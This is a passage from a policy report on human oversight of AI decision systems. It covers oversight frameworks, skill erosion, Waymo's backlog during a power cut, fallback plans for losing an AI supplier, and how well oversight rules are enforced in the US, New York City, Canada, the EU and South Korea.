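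Several recent rules exempt some AI systems from stricter duties when a person makes or approves the decision. They include rules from the US Office of Personnel Management and South Korea's science ministry, and Vietnam's list of high-risk systems. The Amsterdam ruling on Uber shows that a court can refuse to count symbolic review as human involvement, but only after somebody has sued.

Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain, under Green's proposal, why one suits the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly argues for human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the specific use.

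The main objection is that agencies rarely test their existing human decisions to this standard. The clinicians reading knee scans made far fewer mistakes with AI even though it sometimes misled them, and a rule requiring nearly perfect oversight before the tool could be used would have left more patients with a wrong diagnosis. But Green does not require perfection, and a study like that one could provide the evidence he asks for. The objection is stronger in hiring or child welfare, where the right answer is often unknown and a convincing trial could take years.

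### Oversight as something to build and test

Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis, including the danger that oversight creates an illusion of control. They respond by treating oversight as a system that somebody has to design. In their framework, the overseer watches the AI, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes and then watches the effect of the intervention. Each step can fail for a different reason:

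- The information may never reach the overseer, or may arrive too late.
- The overseer may miss it on a crowded screen, or misread it.
- The overseer may lack the authority, the skill or the willingness to act.
- The available intervention may be too slow, too costly or unsuited to the fault.

Identifying what prevents a person from overriding a system is more useful than a general instruction to oversee it, because the agency then knows what to fix. Knight Capital's staff could not see a trading limit because it was missing from their screen, and training would not have solved that. A recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reinstate an applicant has a different problem, which a better screen would not solve.

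The framework includes a template for recording who watches what, what they can do, and when. Its designers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template showed that two overseers shared responsibility, so each might leave the checking to the other. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches could create the same problem unless the two people actually work separately.

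Gaube and colleagues set three standards for success, each harder to meet than the last: people can take over when the AI fails, they can also detect its errors, and the person and the AI together do better than either could alone. The clinicians in the knee study met the third standard on average, but the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice did not reliably meet even the second.

The only evidence for the template so far is that it helped its designers think through four examples. They have not shown that organisations that use it cause less harm. They also do not say what should happen where effective oversight is impossible, whereas Green would not let an agency go ahead in that case. For software that runs too fast or in too many copies for anyone to follow, they suggest building in limits before deployment.

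The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to do while evidence is missing. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool. Under the template approach, an agency could fill in the template carefully, find several weaknesses and still launch the tool. Langer and colleagues propose testing overseers with planted errors under the AI Act. Such tests would be useful in both approaches, as long as a bad result could stop the launch.

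### Skills that fade

A fallback to manual work works only if people can still do the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined this at four centres in Poland that began using AI around the end of 2021. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study covered only examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

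Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were comparable, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

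But the study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, and something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate in examinations that used AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If AI improves detection, as earlier trials found, this lower rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study also provides little evidence about trainees, or about whether the skill returns after a few weeks of practice.

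The study suggests that an organisation should measure how well staff perform without AI after introducing it, because their unaided performance may fall sooner than managers expect. It does not show that AI makes doctors worse in general.

Office workers can also lose skills when software does their work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The vicious circles of skill erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounts with software. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the software was running.

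Bauer explains that staff can lose the ability to take over from an AI system without anyone noticing, because the loss does not show in the system's output. The ability decays fastest when the system works well, because nobody has to use it. Good results this month are therefore little evidence of how staff would manage without the system next month.

The benefits agency could address this by sending some claims to caseworkers without a score. If 12 caseworkers handle 2,400 claims a week and 5% of the claims have no score, each caseworker assesses ten a week unaided. This takes some extra time, but it keeps the skill in use and lets the agency continually compare decisions made with and without the model. The agency would then see a fall in unaided accuracy before it needed the fallback.

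### The day the traffic lights went out

The fallback for Waymo's driverless taxis worked for one car at a time. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions with their hazard lights on and blocked the traffic behind them.

Waymo explained a few days later, in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they have understood the situation. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it was running fewer cars. On that Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars stayed where they were while they waited for an answer.

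A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They cope easily with 15, but at 25 a minute the queue grows by five every minute:

30 minutes × 5 = 150 cars waiting

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes for the newest request

That is a long time to stand in a junction, and each stationary car makes the next junction more difficult for the others.

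Waymo suspended its service that evening, told cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in stages. It resumed service the next day. It then began updating the software to give cars information about power cuts and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. The update means cars request human help less often, which is sensible if they handle dark signals correctly almost every time. The figure of 7,000 crossings gives some support for that, but it comes from Waymo and does not show how long the stopped cars waited.

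As a last resort, the UN's driving rules have a car stop with its hazard lights on. This is usually safe enough for one car, but a hundred stopped cars can hold up a fire engine. A company with a large fleet therefore also needs a fallback plan for the whole fleet, such as side streets where cars can wait and staff who can move them when the phone network is busy.

The benefits agency could have the same problem. Ten caseworkers who each need ten minutes per flag can clear 150 flags in two and a half hours. If a faulty update produces 3,000 flags, they need 50 hours. Hiring an eleventh caseworker would help little. Whether families receive their rent money during those 50 hours depends on what the software does with a claim while it waits for review.

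### If the AI supplier is cut off

An organisation can lose access to its AI even if the model has no fault. A government may order a shutdown, the supplier may go bankrupt or withdraw the product, or a dispute may end the contract. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that shutdown laws could disrupt everyday work around the world and that organisations need a plan. The number of proposals is growing. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, he lists an AI Emergency Button Act, which Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced on 24 September 2026.

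Companies have already lost access to AI models at short notice. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf, which makes coding software, had less than five days' warning, according to its chief executive, Varun Mohan. It could turn to other firms that hosted the same models and to other developers' models, but it had to restrict some users while it looked for capacity.

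The benefits agency would need at least the following.

| Need | What it means for the agency | What a drill can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough caseworkers for urgent claims, and someone who decides which claims can wait | How many claims they clear in a day |
| Skills | Regular work on real claims without a score | Errors that the model had been hiding |
| Records | Claims, pending suspensions and payment details in a form that staff can open without the vendor's software | Missing or unreadable files |
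| Second supplier | A tested substitute, preferably built on a different underlying model | Whether its scores mean the same thing |
| Authority | A standing rule that lets staff pay without a score | Delays while someone looks for a signature |

Staff numbers are likely to be the tightest limit. Suppose 1,500 claims arrive each day and the agency has 30 caseworkers, who normally check only the flagged ones. If each caseworker can fully assess 12 claims a day, together they clear 360, less than a quarter of the total. The agency cannot restore its old process, so it should decide in advance which claims to pay after only a light check. Otherwise, 11,400 households will be waiting after two working weeks.

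An agency that keeps a second AI supplier as a fallback still has work to do. The two vendors may depend on the same frontier model, in which case one shutdown order would stop both. Even if the models are independent, a score of 70 from one may not mean the same as a score of 70 from the other. The agency has to run both on past claims and set a new threshold before it needs the substitute, then repeat this whenever either vendor updates its model. For a small organisation, a simple set of rules that staff understand may be a better fallback than a second AI contract.

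It could instead pay an outside firm to keep trained people on call, but it would have difficulty telling whether they were any good. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, suggests looking at how much the firm promises to pay if its people fail, because a competent firm can make that promise more cheaply than an incompetent one. To compensate the client in full on average, the promised payment must be at least the loss divided by the chance of proving the failure. If the loss is €1 million and the chance is 50%, that comes to:

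€1 million ÷ 0.5 = €2 million

The agency can collect twice the actual loss only if the firm has that much money and a court is willing to enforce the payment. Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining such skills as a reason to enforce one. The agency may therefore be unable to collect the full amount set in a contract of this kind.

Drills are the only way to find out whether these arrangements work together. An agency might begin with a planned half-day in one office and later switch the model off without warning staff, with a small team ready to restore it if urgent payments start to run late. It should measure both whether the software stops and how long claimants wait. The agency also needs to end the drill carefully, since Knight Capital left test data in a live system after one. Before switching the model back on, the agency must load the claims that caseworkers decided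 by hand, or the model may flag the same families again.

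## Have the requirements been enforced?

Regulators have rarely enforced the AI-specific rules on human control. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it, and several missed the date without any visible penalty. New York City's law on hiring algorithms leaves employers to judge whether it covers them, and few have published the audits it requires. The EU's human oversight duties do not apply yet, and South Korea has postponed fines.

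A missing record does not prove a breach, however. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers.

### What US agencies reported

US agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' unofficial register built from government data, shows that 41 agencies listed 3,611 uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, Justice 114 and Homeland Security 55.

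OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) turned the minimum practices into a form. One multiple-choice question asks whether a high-impact use has an appropriate fail-safe, and another asks whether people can appeal. AI Analytics counted the answers for the 445 high-impact uses:

| Answer | Fail-safe | Appeal process |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 37 | 16 |
| In progress | 81 | 78 |
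| Not applicable | 10 | 34 |
| No answer | 317 | 317 |

Among the 128 high-impact uses with an answer, 29% had an established fail-safe. That is 8% of all high-impact uses, but the rest did not necessarily lack one. Some of the blanks belong to pilots and systems still in development, and OMB required these answers only for fully deployed uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

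Some agencies filled the gaps around the deadline. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and checked their inventories in April.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all practices reported in place |
| Veterans Affairs | Answers for all 90 deployed high-impact uses; four uses retired or moved back to development |
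| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One pilot retired; two other uses with no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One use reclassified; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services | No updated inventory |

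The Environmental Protection Agency's entry is fairly direct evidence of non-compliance, because the agency recorded that a deployed system did not meet the requirements after the deadline. NASA's entry is similar, although a spokesperson told FedScoop that the system had the proper guardrails. The five departments without an update may have done the work and not published it.

MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that in January the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact AI uses and was still working on the fail-safes. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* (2026) reports that all nine were already in use for law enforcement. Without an April update, the public could not tell whether the FBI had finished the work, switched the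 systems off, or kept using them with the work unfinished.

No government-wide count seems to exist of how many uses complied by 3 April.

### Extensions, waivers and stops

Agencies had relied heavily on extensions under the earlier memo. In December 2024 they reported 227 uses that affected rights or safety, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* (2024). That total later grew to 351. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) reports that OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses. If all 206 were among the original 227, about nine in ten of those uses received an extension.

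The 2025 memo has no provision for extensions. An agency that wasn't ready could stop using the system, waive a requirement, or show that the requirements did not apply to the system.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need the waiver.

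Some agencies did stop using systems. Labor said it had "paused or discontinued" every use that fell short, and NASA said it had removed such uses. Neither agency identified the systems or said whether they had been making decisions about people, so it is hard to judge how much the rule prevented. The four changes at Veterans Affairs can be counted, but the department could have made them for reasons other than the rule.

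### How a system leaves the high-impact category

The easiest way to comply was to reclassify a system. Agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many reasoned that the AI's output was not "a principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the 2024 memo, told FedScoop that this is hard to judge when a system informs a person, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process would be easier.

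Homeland Security used this exemption more than most agencies. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact uses and had exempted another 46 that it first presumed to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The exempted uses made up 47% of the combined total, compared with about 20% across the government.

Some of those exemptions may be justified. Brookings matched uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. Agencies do not appear to have emptied the high-impact category, but the downgrades included tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices, where a mistake could be serious.

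Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of its risk sections but had also reclassified some systems so that the rules no longer covered them. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had published. Under OMB's memo, an agency must publish a summary of each such decision and its justification, unless law or government policy prevents it. Omitting the reason may therefore breach the memo, even if the downgrade was correct.

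Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. Pilot status can exempt a system from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's answers about risk, all of which had been "in-progress".

ICE also retired two high-impact systems. One was the "Hurricane Score", which had rated people in immigration proceedings since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The other screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use for only a few months. The July update listed both as retired, but it is unclear whether ICE stopped using them before or after the April deadline, or whether the rule was the cause. ICE's rapid hiring and its vetting of recruits were also under scrutiny at the time.

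ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app, to identify people in the field in May 2025. In January 2026, according to FedScoop, ICE had not completed an impact assessment or established a fail-safe or an appeal process. ICE was not yet violating the memo, because agencies had until April to comply, but anyone the app misidentified in January lacked these protections.

### What auditors can find

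An inventory depends on agencies reporting their own systems. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the Internal Revenue Service's list. The tax agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. It considered 65 of them too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so the public could see fewer than half.

GAO also found several AI tools that were missing even from the internal list. Officials said the tax authority had contracted for these tools to help build criminal cases. Other systems were added to the inventory late. Work on a tool that looks for possible insider threats began in November 2022, but the authority did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. The authority agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including better quality checks.

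The Small Business Administration published no inventory of its AI uses until March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. It had used machine learning since at least 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. That tool, which is no longer in use, resembled the housing-benefit model, and the public could not look it up in any official list.

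GAO's two audits deal mainly with reporting, planning and staff. Inspectors general, who audit their own departments, have examined oversight more directly. The Veterans Affairs inspector general found that the department had given clinical staff AI chat tools without proper oversight, which created "risks for patient safety", according to FedScoop (2026). The study ended in February, so it does not contradict the department's statement in April that it had complied. The Agriculture Department's inspector general found that the department's critical AI systems did not fully meet governance and security requirements, MeriTalk reports.

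### New York employers who decide they are not covered

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, such as assessment by a person, but the employer does not have to provide one.

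The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly and apply it only when the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

The supermarket chain's tool would be covered because it automatically rejects anyone who scores below 40. If the chain instead showed the score to recruiters and told them to give it the same weight as work experience, it could argue that the law no longer applied. The recruiters might still reject almost everyone who scored below 40, but only the chain would have the records to show this, and the chain also decides whether it needs an audit.

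For their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audits published by 18 employers, fewer than 5% of the total, and notices to candidates from 13.

The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because the absence of an audit fits either explanation. But the law was meant to inform applicants, and it has not done so if they cannot even find out whether it applies.

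The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 gives stronger evidence of weak enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These were not proven violations, but the difference is too large to explain by a few borderline judgements.

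The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the requirements and had received only two about these tools. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 information line did not reach the right place. Fixing the line would have helped little, because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to call.

The fines are not trivial on paper. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. For 30 days the maximum is:

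$500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000

If inspectors catch one violation in 17, the expected cost falls to about $2,600, even for a company the city reviews. Finding more of the violations would do more than raising the fine.

### Canada's missing denominator

Canadian departments must publish an impact assessment for each system covered by the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University compiled a register of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested. The government had published 18 impact assessments at the time.

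Dividing 18 by 303 gives 6%, but this is not a compliance rate, because many tools on the register played no part in administrative decisions. The directive also did not apply to systems that departments had bought or developed before April 2020. In November 2025 the government published its own register of more than 400 AI systems, many of which also would not need an assessment.

A real compliance rate can't be calculated without a count of the systems that the directive covers, and neither register provides one. The government could easily fix this by adding a field to its register that says whether the directive applies to each system and, if not, why. Even then, a published assessment would show only what a department had promised, so someone would still have to check whether an official really makes the final decision in a Level III system and whether the contingency plan works.

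### Nothing to fine yet in the EU and South Korea

EU member states had to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act by 2 August 2025. Denmark passed its law that May, and Spain already had an AI supervision agency, AESIA. Italy and Ireland named their authorities in September, and Finland's national law took effect in January 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, six months after the deadline.

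It is harder to find out whether these bodies have enough staff. Member states must report to the European Commission every two years on their authorities' money and personnel, and the Act requires those authorities to have expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights. A country can meet the deadline by giving the work to an existing telecoms or product regulator, which may then need years to hire people who can assess a recruitment tool. Ireland divided the work among 15 authorities, which puts sector specialists in charge but requires each authority to have some knowledge of AI.

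No authority can yet penalise a provider for a missing stop function under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the article does not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The absence of fines therefore does not show how well companies comply or how strict the authorities will be.

South Korea's law is in force, but by early December 2026 the science ministry does not appear to have announced any corrective order or fine for poor human supervision. This shows little, because the ministry has allowed a grace period and interprets "high-impact" narrowly. The first real test will be whether it starts routine inspections after the grace period, which ends in late January 2027 at the earliest.

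### Why binding rules go unenforced

Delay explains part of the US record. Agencies have known since March 2024 roughly what safeguards they would need. Their first deadline was December 2024, but OMB gave 206 uses another year, and the 2025 memo set a new deadline of April 2026. Homeland Security filled in most of its answers 28 months after the first memo. Some delay is reasonable because testing a medical system takes time, but agencies have less reason to prepare for a deadline when earlier ones have moved.

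Agencies also differ in their resources. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to build the same safeguards as larger ones, including agencies whose tools matter most to people on low incomes. If so, stricter inspection alone would mainly lead to more exemptions, and those agencies would also need more staff.

Self-classification is a larger problem, because the organisation that would pay for the safeguards decides whether it needs them. An agency's published statement about a "principal basis" does not show whether the agency is being truthful. Agencies must report these decisions to OMB, but the memo does not require anyone outside the agency to check them. Having outsiders check a random sample of downgrades would cost far less than inspecting every system, and agencies that gave weak excuses would risk being caught.

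Even a thorough inspector could be looking at the wrong evidence, because a form can show that an agency assigned a reviewer without showing that the reviewer could change the outcome. Suppose the housing-benefit agency filled in the US form for its fraud model. It could truthfully report that its caseworkers had been trained, that claimants could appeal and that the model had a fail-safe. The form would not show that a caseworker needed two signatures to release a payment, or that nobody had released one since March.

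The agency's own payment system would provide better evidence by showing how many flags caseworkers reversed, how long claimants then waited for their money, and what happened the last time staff switched the model off. An inspector could also deliberately enter a few wrong flags and track those cases through to payment.

Older laws have produced this kind of evidence because someone had the power to demand it. The Amsterdam court made Uber prove that its reviewers exercised real judgement, and the SEC reconstructed Knight Capital's failure almost minute by minute. In both cases harm had already occurred, and either an affected driver or a regulator with investigators pursued it. If a US agency wrongly flags a claimant, she cannot enforce OMB's memo. Unless another law helps her, she depends on OMB or an auditor deciding to investigate.
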